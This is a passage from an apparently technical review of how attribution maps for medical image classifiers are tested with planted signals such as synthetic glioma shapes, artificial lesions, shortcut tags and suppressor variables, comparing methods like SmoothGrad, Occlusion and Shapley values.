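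Even with better agreement, the ratings would not test faithfulness, because a surgeon can't see what the network computed. One participant complained that a map was "prioritizing ventricles over anywhere where the tumor is" and said they would not accept the prediction even if it was correct. The map may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown that the network used the ventricles, in which case the surgeon was objecting to the network. The same surgeon seemed to recognise this, and said that such a map would lower their trust in the model but reassure them that the system was showing the basis for its prediction.

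### Right and wrong predictions

Plausibility could still be useful if doctors could recognize wrong predictions by their implausible maps. Jin and colleagues tested this by comparing the MSFI scores of correctly and incorrectly graded patients. The difference was largest for Occlusion, with a median of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, followed by Feature Ablation, with medians of 0.70 and 0.48. Four other methods showed smaller differences that were also statistically significant, and the remaining ten showed none. On the knees, no method's scores distinguished right from wrong predictions.

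Even for Occlusion, the scores for correct and incorrect predictions overlapped so much that a doctor could not tell from one map's score whether the prediction was right. Part of the difference between the two groups came from tumour grade, because maps of high-grade tumours scored higher whether or not the prediction was correct. Only Occlusion and Feature Ablation still showed a significant difference among patients whose tumours the network classified as high-grade, and no method did among those classified as low-grade.

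The evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values. With about 74 test patients and 89.5% accuracy, each of the five networks made about eight mistakes, or roughly 39 in total. The researchers pooled the networks' results, so a patient who was hard to classify could appear among the mistakes up to five times, and the statistical test treats those as separate cases. They note that the test needs enough wrong predictions, which are scarce when a network is accurate and the test set is small.

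A faithful method could also fail this test. A network may base a wrong prediction on the right tumour, and a faithful map would then highlight that tumour, just as it would for a correct prediction.

### The five guidelines

Jin and colleagues organised their tests under five requirements for explanations in medicine, the Clinical XAI Guidelines ("XAI" is short for explainable AI):

| Guideline | Requirement | Result for the sixteen methods |
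|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Doctors need no technical knowledge to read the explanation | Met |
| Clinical relevance | It fits the way doctors reason | Partly met |
| Truthfulness | It reflects how the model reached its decision | Not met |
| Informative plausibility | Its plausibility helps doctors judge whether the decision is right | Not met |
| Computational efficiency | It arrives within an acceptable time | Mostly met |

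The finding on truthfulness combines the synthetic scores with the removal and modality tests. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no known way to weight the three. The weights matter a good deal because the tests favour different methods. For the 2024 study they needed a single method and picked SmoothGrad as the most truthful of the sixteen. It had the best modality score on gliomas and a high removal score, but it came second to last on the synthetic tumours. They would have picked Guided Backpropagation if they had used only the synthetic scores.

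In that study, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade gliomas from 25 scans. The surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% after seeing the network's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing the map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The maps led them to change only 13 of 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. In interviews, they said that the maps showed which areas the network used but not which features it detected there or why they mattered.

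## Other experiments that plant a known signal in images

Researchers have tested attribution maps with many planted signals besides tumour shape, such as hospital tags on X-rays and blurred backgrounds in photographs. Some experiments include controls that the synthetic glioma study lacks, such as an edge filter or an untrained network. In others, researchers tested whether someone who doesn't already suspect the cue would notice it from a map.

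### Artificial lesions in one MRI modality

Budding, Eitel and Ritter, in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, built a framework that generates images with artificial lesions in known places. The backgrounds were either slices of brain MRI or Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that looks like clouds. The heatmaps varied strongly between attribution methods and between backgrounds, so a ranking of methods on noise may not hold for brain scans.

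All three also worked on a larger study with nearly the same cue as the synthetic gliomas. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, took T1 slices from 1,007 healthy adults and added three to five small bright lesions to each. The lesions in a slice are either all round or all irregular, and the network has to tell which. They imitate white matter hyperintensities, spots that are common in ageing brains. (Real ones are bright on T2 and FLAIR but tend to be dark on T1, which matters little for the test.)

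Unlike Jin and colleagues, they defined roundness with a number. For a lesion with area A and perimeter p, the compactness is

C = 4πA / p²

Lesions had to score above 0.8 for roundness to count as round and below 0.4 to count as irregular. A circle scores 1, a square scores 0.79, and a bar six times as long as it is wide scores 0.38. The program smooths random noise, turns it into black and white blobs, and keeps those that meet either condition. Larger blobs made this way are probably more ragged, so the irregular lesions may also be bigger on average. Size would then give the network a second cue, in the same place in the image as shape.

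To score a map, Oliveira and colleagues counted the pixels in the lesions, took the same number of the map's highest-scoring pixels, and calculated the share that fell inside the lesions. They applied the same score to two edge filters and to a network with random weights, controls that the synthetic glioma study lacked. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) report in *EXACT* that popular attribution methods can do worse than simple edge detection in this group's benchmarks.

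Oliveira and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how a network's earlier training affects its attribution maps. They started with two copies of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. One had learned to classify photographs, and the other to tell men's brain slices from women's. They then retrained one to five of each network's five blocks of convolutional layers on the lesions. Every network exceeded 90% accuracy except those with only one retrained block.

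The networks pretrained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately, but in some settings their maps were considerably worse, especially with Deconvolution. Among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on MRI gave better maps with every method. The synthetic glioma scores may also depend on pretraining, because Jin and colleagues started from a network trained on other images. The sixteen methods might have ranked differently on a DenseNet121 with different pretraining.

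Even on slices that all the networks classified correctly, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. Some low scores may be unfair, because all the lesions in a slice have the same type and a network could classify the slice correctly from just one. If it used one of four equally large lesions, a faithful map could score as low as 0.25.

Clark and colleagues address this with importance mass accuracy, the share of a map's total heat that lies inside the lesions. A map that highlights one lesion and nothing else scores 1. For a single scan, the calculation is almost the same as MSFI. They include the measure in EXACT, a prototype web platform where users submit the code of an attribution method and receive scores on several planted-signal datasets. The platform could add newer methods to the comparison without a new study for each. When the platform's developers wrote the paper,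 they had tested it only on images of Tetris-like shapes, but they planned to make the lesion slices available by publication.

### Making the network depend on the cue

In the lesion slices, no other object reveals the label. When an image contains a second cue, it is less clear which one the network uses. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then correctly classified 97% of sky and bamboo pictures that contained no animal. The researchers concluded that it had learned the backgrounds, and compared the maps from fifteen methods with a reference map that highlighted only the background.

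They measured the resemblance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.1. Against a second reference, all fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98. But that reference depended partly on the method being tested, because the researchers weighted the background by the map the method produced for a background without an animal. An edge filter should also score well against this reference, since most of the bamboo's edges are the same with or without a dog in front of them.

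Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute that a correct map must highlight only the background. A network they trained on the same dataset was highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together. A map that highlights the dog may therefore be right. The 97% shows that the background is enough for the network, and the conflict test by Jin and colleagues shows that T1C is enough to decide the answer, but neither result shows that the network ignores the other cue.

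Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier benchmark. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared attribution maps between pairs of networks and pairs of images, so that researchers need to know only which feature matters more. Some methods were more likely than others to overstate a feature's importance. Under this benchmark, a map should highlight a foreground object that predicts the background's class, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a network can classify the background without using that object.

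Their own solution is to make the real object useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and kept each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A network that looks only at the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, each new label is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the species. The researchers then added a watermark, blur or noise to every image with a positive label, or changed its brightness or hue. Only this alteration predicts the label, so a network with high accuracy must be using it. A network that guesses has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy on a test set of 200 images.

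Of the 100 networks that Zhou and colleagues trained in this way, 70 exceeded 95%. A correct map of such a network should put nearly all its heat in the altered region, but no method did so consistently. The best, SHAP, put an average of 69% of its heat in regions that covered 40% of the image, so the average pixel inside the region had only about 3.3 times as much heat as the average pixel outside it.

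In the synthetic gliomas, the alignment probability of FLAIR has the same role as r. The network can still gain something from FLAIR at 70%, but at 50% the shape on FLAIR would contain no information about the label, and heat on it would be much harder to justify. Changing only this probability to 50% and retraining the network would remove most of the doubt about what a correct map looks like.

Zhou and colleagues also note that a network can use the absence of a cue. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. They therefore treat every place where any version of the cue could appear as relevant. For tumours, this would include the tissue an irregular tumour might have bulged into. The lesion masks of Jin and colleagues cover only the tumour that is present, so a map scores lower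 if it highlights the healthy tissue just outside a round tumour.

### Known and unsuspected shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied planted cues both when the person checking a network knows where to look for the cue and when they don't, as when a hospital checks a network it has bought. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each case they gave one class a shortcut: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

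To check whether a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the shortcut's class. They treated a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut. This test is more direct than the conflict test on synthetic tumours because the researchers changed one thing in an otherwise ordinary image.

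They then showed images with the tag to both kinds of network. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps and a reference map that highlights only the tag. Each cell lists the value for the network that uses the tag first, then the value for the normal network.

| Method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.42 | 0.71 and 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.76 and 0.73 |
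| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 and 0.46 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 and 0.61 | 0.76 and 0.63 | 0.88 and 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. For Gradient on the dog images, the normal network's maps match the reference better than those of the network that uses the tag. Guided Backpropagation has the highest score in every column for both networks. A map that highlights a suspicious tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it.

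Jin and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison on the synthetic tumours. They could train another network on images with the roles of the modalities reversed, so that the shape always matched the label on FLAIR and matched it 70% of the time on T1C. Most of a faithful method's heat should then move from T1C to FLAIR.

People who don't know about a shortcut may examine only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the two networks' maps on such images, reasoning that nobody would notice a problem if the maps looked alike. On the hand X-rays, the SSIM was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a range they describe as weak similarity. They still concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. The lower figures are hard to interpret without also comparing two normal networks, since different random starting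 weights can also change a map.

Their study of 200 people is easier to interpret. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a network that classifies dog breeds, and one group received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for a network that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
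| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV, the concept-based method from the caption experiment, rejected the network. The median rating with SmoothGrad was 3, the middle of the scale. In the earlier study of birds and dogs, most of the 54 participants said that the maps for the network with the shortcut did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

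In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that maps contain more information about shortcuts than people can see. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each of three shortcuts in simple computer-drawn images, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using the maps of 140 of these networks, and tested it on the other 60.

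| Shortcut | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on images of the shortcut's class that lack the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 84% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 86% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the maps differ even when the shortcut is absent. However, the classifier had learned from the maps of many networks with the same shortcut it had to detect. A hospital with one network and no labelled examples of the fault can't train such a classifier.

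Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the SSIM scores. In one of their tests, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known stripe, almost the same as the 1.000 for ideal maps. A high SSIM therefore means little without a baseline, though the gap between good and useless maps will vary with the images.

Another approach is to look for the shortcut in the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep but not pictures of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep in these pictures, so it didn't show that the missing square had caused the mistake.

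Bacha and George instead measured whether training on a given image would push the network's weights in the same direction as training on the test image:

S = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the network's error with respect to its weights. They then computed how S changes with each pixel of the training image, and the map highlighted the red square. In a separate check on small photographs, they gave a network one extra training step on an image with only its top 10% of pixels kept. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%. The method needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a trained network may not have.

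### Cues that affect the whole image

Unlike tags and lesions, which occupy particular pixels, a scanner's settings can alter every pixel in an image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) created such a shortcut in real breast MRI by choosing which patients' slices to include. Its networks had to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. In the training and validation sets, every tumour slice came from a scanner with a field strength of 1.5 tesla and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla scanner. In another version, tumour slices faced up and tumour-free slices faced down.

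The networks' accuracy on a test set without these links shows how much they relied on the links. The table gives the results for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, in that order.

| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% and 76% | 77% and 81% |
| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Field strength | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
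| Orientation | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |

Ethnicity predicted the label perfectly in the training data too, yet the networks still learned to recognise tumours fairly well. So a perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that a network will depend on a cue. The cue also has to be easy to learn. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that networks' reliance on a shortcut also depended on how strongly it correlated with the label in training.

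Won and colleagues did not test attribution maps. If someone did, it would be hard to say what a correct map of the field-strength network looks like. Suppose that the network recognises the scanner by the average brightness of the N pixels:

S = (1/N) Σₚ x(p)

The derivative is 1/N at every pixel, so a perfect gradient map is uniform. Occlusion does no better, because covering a 16 × 16 patch of a 256 × 256 image changes only one pixel in 256. If the network uses contrast instead, measured as the variance of the pixels, the derivative is

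∂S/∂x(p) = (2/N) · (x(p) − x̄)

where x̄ is the average brightness. After the usual removal of negative values, this map highlights whatever is brighter than average. On a scan with a bright tumour it would highlight the tumour, and a doctor could take it as proof that the network was looking at the disease.

Scoring such maps against a planted region is also pointless, because the region is the whole image and every map has 100% of its heat inside it. A network might measure the cue in only one place, such as the empty air around the body, where nothing hides the scanner's noise. A faithful map would then highlight the air, but researchers could not know this in advance.

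Won and colleagues call orientation a local feature, because flipping an image only rearranges its parts. Orientation poses much the same problem for an attribution test. A network could recognise it from the chest wall or from anything else that differs between top and bottom, so several different maps could be right.

Even a cue with a clear boundary can be hard to identify from an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background of their images, but the blur was hard to detect with any of the methods they tested. When a map highlights the background, the viewer can't tell whether the network is responding to the blur or to an object there. The neurosurgeons who worked with SmoothGrad maps similarly complained that they couldn't tell what the network was responding to in a highlighted tumour.

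Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, therefore score named concepts instead of pixels. Their method, which builds on TCAV, has three steps:

1. A model trained on images and captions rates how strongly each image shows a concept, such as "red".
2. A linear regression finds the direction v in the tested model's internal activations that best tracks those ratings.
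3. The program computes how fast the model's answer changes along that direction, averaged over the images.

With S as the score for an answer and aᵢ as the activations for image i, the result is

ψ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · v

To validate the method, the researchers trained models on pictures of simple shapes in which a feature such as colour predicted the label to varying degrees. They measured how much each feature affected the trained model's output and compared this with ψ. The correlation was 0.53 overall and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two, top versus bottom and left versus right, which are the kind of information a heatmap provides.

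In a further test, a feature predicted one answer in training but the opposite answer in the images used for the audit. The method found the true direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases. A simpler approach, which only correlates concepts with the model's answers, did so in 18%. Janizek and colleagues used a measured effect as the reference throughout, so they did not have to assume that a model relied on a cue just because the cue was in the data.

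### Using planted shapes to test other tools

Planted signals can also test the usual measures of map quality. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The six classes shared the same backgrounds, and four types of network reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers compared maps from ten attribution methods with the true position of each shape, then checked which quality measures agreed with that comparison.

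Average Drop, a popular measure, agreed least. It shows the network only the highlighted parts of an image and records how much its confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. ROAD did better. It removes a share of the pixels, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and compares the network's confidence in the two cases. It fills the gaps with values blended from nearby pixels, whereas Jin and colleagues filled them with zeros in their removal test on gliomas.

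The best agreement came from ARCC, a new measure that combines ROAD with rewards for compact and stable maps. This may be partly because many of the planted shapes are small, so a measure that favours compact maps will tend to agree with their outlines. On another synthetic dataset, of birds with removable parts, Domeniconi and colleagues found no clear difference between ARCC and ROAD. Running ROAD on the synthetic gliomas would show whether the disagreement between MSFI and the removal test comes partly from the black gaps.

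*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) uses planted circles to test a generator that turns an abnormal image into a normal one and maps the difference between them. The table gives the intersection over union between each map and the true region, as a percentage. VA-GAN is an older generator of the same kind, and CAM is the predecessor of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Circles in noise | Tumours in BraTS |
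|---|---|---|
| CAM | 10.4 | 30.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.7 | 54.7 |
| VA-GAN | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Murtaza's generator | 91.4 | 91.4 |

The generators are far better at outlining the abnormality, but they learn the difference between normal and abnormal images directly from the data and don't explain a separate classifier. CAM and Grad-CAM explain a classifier, which can detect a circle from a small part of its edge. A map that shows only that part would be faithful to the classifier and still get a low score. Murtaza also says that methods of this kind show only the minimal features a classifier needs, but treats this as a defect.

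None of these experiments plants a cue in one MRI modality but not the others. Hasić and colleagues come closest by pairing digit images with text records, but these are not scans of the same object. Only the synthetic glioma dataset can be used to test whether an attribution map highlights the correct scan as well as the correct location. The table summarises the main experiments.

| Study | Signal planted | Images | How researchers checked reliance | Result |
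|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budding and colleagues | Artificial lesions | Perlin noise and brain MRI | Known lesion positions | Maps varied with method and background |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Round or irregular lesions | T1 brain slices | Accuracy above 90% for most networks | Pre-training on MRI gave better maps at equal accuracy |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Sky or bamboo background | Photographs of birds and dogs | 97% accuracy on backgrounds alone | Maps highlighted the background, but people did not firmly reject the network |
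| Zhou and colleagues | Watermark, blur, noise, brightness or hue | Photographs of birds | Random labels, so only the cue was useful | Best method put 69% of its heat in the right region |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Tag, stripes or blur | X-rays and photographs of dogs | Adding the cue changed over 85% of answers | Maps highlighted tags even when the network ignored them |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Square, stripe or noise | Computer-drawn shapes | Networks trained with and without the shortcut | A classifier detected reliance from maps 72% to 83% of the time |
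| Bacha and George | Red square | Photographs of sheep and cows | Errors on sheep without the square | Grad-CAM missed the cue, but maps of training images showed it |
| Won and colleagues | Field strength or orientation | Breast MRI | Accuracy fell to 52–55% without the link | Strong reliance; no attribution maps tested |
| Janizek and colleagues | Colour, shape, position and other features | Computer-drawn shapes | Measured effect of each feature | Concept scores worked for six of eight pairs |
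| Domeniconi and colleagues | Geometric shapes | Crowded drawings | About 99% accuracy with uninformative backgrounds | Average Drop was the least reliable quality measure |
| Murtaza | Circles | Random noise | No check of a classifier's reliance | Generators outlined the circles far better than Grad-CAM |

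## When a planted correlation is the wrong answer key

All of these experiments start from a known link between a feature and the label, and most score a map by whether it highlights that feature. But a network can depend on an input that is unrelated to the label, or on a combination of inputs that are each uninformative alone. It can also use a cue from pixels outside the region the researchers marked. In each case, a map can correctly show what the network uses and still be scored as wrong.

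### A scan that helps without predicting the label

Suppose that contrast enhancement adds 2 units of brightness to a high-grade tumour and nothing to a low-grade one. The tissue also has a brightness of its own, which averages 10 units and varies between patients with a standard deviation of 2, whatever the grade. Call this the anatomy. The scans then show

T1C = enhancement + anatomy

T1 = anatomy

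T1 alone is useless for grading. If the anatomy follows a normal distribution, T1C alone gives the right grade only 69% of the time, because the variation in anatomy often hides the enhancement. But a network that computes

S = T1C − T1 − 1

and answers "high-grade" when S is positive is always right, since subtracting T1 leaves only the enhancement. Radiologists sometimes subtract the two scans for the same reason, for example when old blood already looks bright on T1.

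Statisticians call an input like T1 a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model by cancelling noise in another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading.

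The network above depends on T1 as strongly as on T1C, with gradients of −1 and 1 respectively. Jin and colleagues gave T1 an importance of 0 in the synthetic dataset because they had planted no cue there. By that standard, heat on T1 is a mistake, although it doesn't affect the MSFI score. The accuracy-based Shapley values they used for real scans would be 0.35 for T1C and 0.15 for T1 if a missing scan were replaced with the average brightness.

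Jin and colleagues set negative values in the maps to zero, which can also hide the fact that the network performs the same subtraction for both tumour grades. For a high-grade tumour with average anatomy, Input × Gradient gives 12 for T1C and −10 for T1. For a low-grade tumour, the map is for the "low-grade" score, which has the opposite sign, so T1C gets −10 and T1 gets 10. Once negative values are set to zero, the high-grade map highlights only T1C and the low-grade map highlights only T1.

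Nobody knows whether their DenseNet121 learned anything similar. It could have used T1 to make the tumour's outline on T1C stand out from the folds of the brain. The cue-conflict test would not have detected this, because its images showed tumours without a brain, so there was no surrounding anatomy for T1 to cancel out.

### The case against crediting T1

Haufe and colleagues argue that maps which highlight suppressors mislead their users. A doctor who sees T1 highlighted may think it shows a sign of the tumour's grade. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may think the model discriminates, when it may be removing the effect of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may mark a feature as important only if that feature is statistically associated with the label.

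*Feature salience* (2026) makes the same argument about watermarks. A model may subtract a watermark to recover the pixels beneath it, and an attribution map can't distinguish this from a shortcut. Someone who "corrects" the model may only make it less accurate.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out which methods violate the requirement. They used two features whose noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only the first feature is associated with the label. The best linear classifier weights them in the ratio

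w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

When the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor gets 2.4 times as much weight. Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all assign it importance. The methods that assign it zero importance use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, computes the covariance of each input with the model's output. In the T1 example, the covariance is 1 for T1C and 0 for T1, because the output contains only the enhancement.

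Feature-removal tests don't resolve whether a map should highlight T1. Removing T1 lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, so these tests give higher scores to maps that highlight it. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw that the tests share with the attribution methods they evaluate.

The group also built benchmarks with suppressors in known places. For *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) generated images as

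x = λ₁ · a · y + λ₂ · d · ρ + λ₃ · η

where y is the label, a is the pattern of pixels that carries it, ρ is a random number unrelated to the label, d is the pattern that carries ρ, and η is noise. The λs set the strength of each part. In the version that Clark and colleagues describe for EXACT, the label controls two blobs on the left of the image and ρ controls two along the top. The patterns share the top-left blob. A classifier can use the other top blob, which says nothing about the label, to clean up the shared one. Most of the methods tested could not tell the suppressor from the informative pixels.

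Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) used harder problems in *XAI-TRIS*, the Tetris-like benchmark on the same platform. Its images are 64 pixels wide, and the models mostly have to tell a T shape from an L shape. In some sets every background pixel varies independently. In others the researchers blurred the noise, so a pixel beside the shape carries information about the noise underneath it and can act as a suppressor. They tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model. The maps usually got worse on the blurred backgrounds, where a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods in two of the four tasks.

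This fits the suppressor explanation, but the researchers chose the strength of the shapes separately for each background, to make the tasks learnable. The drop was clearest in the task with moving and rotating shapes, where the strength was 0.575 for independent noise and 0.375 for blurred noise. That difference could explain some of the drop.

### The case for describing the model

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right attribution depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to change a model's prediction needs to know which inputs the model responds to, while a biologist looking for the causes of a disease needs to know which inputs are related to the disease. The paper compares two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version fills in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, while the observational (or conditional) version uses values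 that fit the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and notes that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. They can therefore disagree on four scans of the same head, which are far from independent.

Switching to the conditional version would not remove the credit for T1. T1 adds nothing if it comes first, but once T1C is known, T1 indicates how much of the brightness is anatomy and so changes the expected score. T1's average contribution over both orders is therefore generally not zero. Wilming and colleagues derived the same result for their two features.

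Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "depends on T1". If a patient's tissue were naturally brighter, both scans would change and the score S would stay the same. Because of cases like this, Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" such a feature at all. But if the patient moved during the T1 scan, or the hospital paired the T1C scan with someone else's T1, the score would change and the grade could be wrong, which a person checking the system needs to know.

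Faithfulness as Jin and colleagues define it concerns the second meaning, so a correct map should credit T1. Haufe and colleagues accept that several kinds of explanation are legitimate, and give the example of a developer who wants to remove unused inputs and so needs a list of everything the model uses. Their requirement is better suited to finding signs of disease than to testing whether a map describes a network.

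Researchers could test whether a trained network uses T1 this way by replacing the healthy brain on T1 with another person's and leaving T1C alone. If the score changes, heat on T1 is legitimate. They could also train a second network on images in which every modality has a different person's brain in the background. These images would be anatomically absurd, but T1 would share no anatomy with the other modalities for the network to cancel. If the second network showed no heat on T1, suppression probably caused the heat in the first.

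### When only the combination matters

A different problem arises when the label depends on how two scans relate to each other. A real example is the T2–FLAIR mismatch sign, in which a tumour is bright on T2 but mostly dark on FLAIR. Such a tumour is likely to be a particular genetic type of glioma.

For an extreme version, let a and b again be the shapes on T1C and FLAIR, +1 for irregular and −1 for round, and let the tumour be high-grade whenever the shapes match. A network can compute

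S = a · b

Each scan alone gives 50% accuracy, and both together give 100%. The table shows how much credit each scan gets for an image with two irregular tumours, if a missing cue counts as 0.

| Way of assigning credit | T1C | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scan to an empty input | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the scan from the complete input | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value or Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

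All three rows are correct calculations about the same network. The last row shows an equal split because its rule treats interchangeable inputs alike, which doesn't mean each scan supplied half of the evidence.

Bhati and colleagues suggest separating the joint part from the rest:

S(x) − S(x̄) = Σₘ Cₘ + I

Here x̄ is a reference image, Cₘ is the contribution of modality m, and I is the remainder due to interactions between modalities. The paper presents this decomposition as a goal, since existing methods don't guarantee it, and doesn't specify how to compute Cₘ. One option is to use the change in output from adding modality m alone to the reference. If both cues are 0 in the reference, both contributions are 0 and I is 1. If the reference has round tumours on both scans, each contribution is −2 and I is 4. A benchmark would therefore have to choose one reference before comparing methods.

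The statistical association property also handles interactions poorly. One XAI-TRIS task puts both shapes in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match in this respect. No single pixel is associated with the label, so under a strict reading of the property, no pixel would be important. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features as important if the design ties them to the label. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that measuring features one at a time excludes suppressors but also assigns zero importance to features that matter only jointly.

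Looking at pairs of features doesn't distinguish the subtraction example from the matching example. On their own, T1 in the first and FLAIR in the second are unrelated to the label, and both become informative once T1C is known. Telling the examples apart requires knowing how the data were produced, which the makers of a synthetic dataset know but a hospital usually doesn't.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method that can handle both. It fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one image, then measures how each input varies with that linear model's output across similar training images. In a test case with three inputs, the label depended on the first two jointly and the third only cancelled noise. LIME, Kernel SHAP and Gradient attributed importance to the third input, while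 PatternLocal attributed almost none to it. The method needs representative training images, preferably aligned like brain scans. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method's settings against the known answers, which isn't possible for real patients.

A dataset maker can measure the interaction directly. For each healthy brain, make four images with every combination of round and irregular tumours on T1C and FLAIR. If R stands for round and J for irregular, with T1C listed first, the interaction is

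¼ [S(J, J) − S(J, R) − S(R, J) + S(R, R)]

This is 1 for the matching network and 0 for the earlier network with S = 2a + b. The same four scores also give each scan's separate effect, which is 0 for both scans in the matching network.

### Where the evidence for a shape lies

When the cue is shape, the tumour mask only roughly marks the pixels that an attribution map should highlight. For example, one tumour might be a circle with a radius of 31 pixels, and another might have an irregular edge that weaves 5 pixels in and out of the same circle six times. The two differ in about 620 pixels, of which roughly 290 are inside the round tumour and 330 are outside it. A map of the round tumour that highlights exactly these pixels has only 47% of its heat inside the mask and covers less than a tenth of the tumour.

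Other benchmark makers have adjusted their targets for related reasons. In the XAI-TRIS tasks where the T is always in one corner and the L in another, Clark and colleagues count both corners as correct. Zhou and colleagues did the same for watermarks that could appear in two places. Oliveira and colleagues blurred the edges of their artificial lesions and included the faint fringe in the target.

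The scoring rule can also give a correct map a poor score. One of the XAI-TRIS scores measures how far a map's attribution would have to move to cover the target evenly. Clark and colleagues compared four hypothetical maps and found that one tracing the outline of the shape scored worst, below one that covered only part of the shape. But the outline would be the correct map for a network that recognises shapes by their edges. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of a dermatologist who judges a mole by its irregular border and so learns little from a map that marks the general area.

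Changing only the outline in the image and marking the pixels that changed would give a better target. The generator by Kim and colleagues might also repaint the whole interior, so this would require copying everything except the outline back from the original. The score should still tolerate gaps within the target, as MSFI does, since a network might need only part of the outline.

Another check is to plant a cue that fills the tumour. In a second dataset, tumours could have the same range of shapes whatever their label, and the brightness of their interior on T1C could indicate the label. Most of the evidence would then lie inside the mask, although a network might compare the tumour with the tissue around it. If the attribution methods ranked the same on both datasets, the imprecise mask would be unlikely to explain the differences between the methods.

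### Generator traces and easy cues

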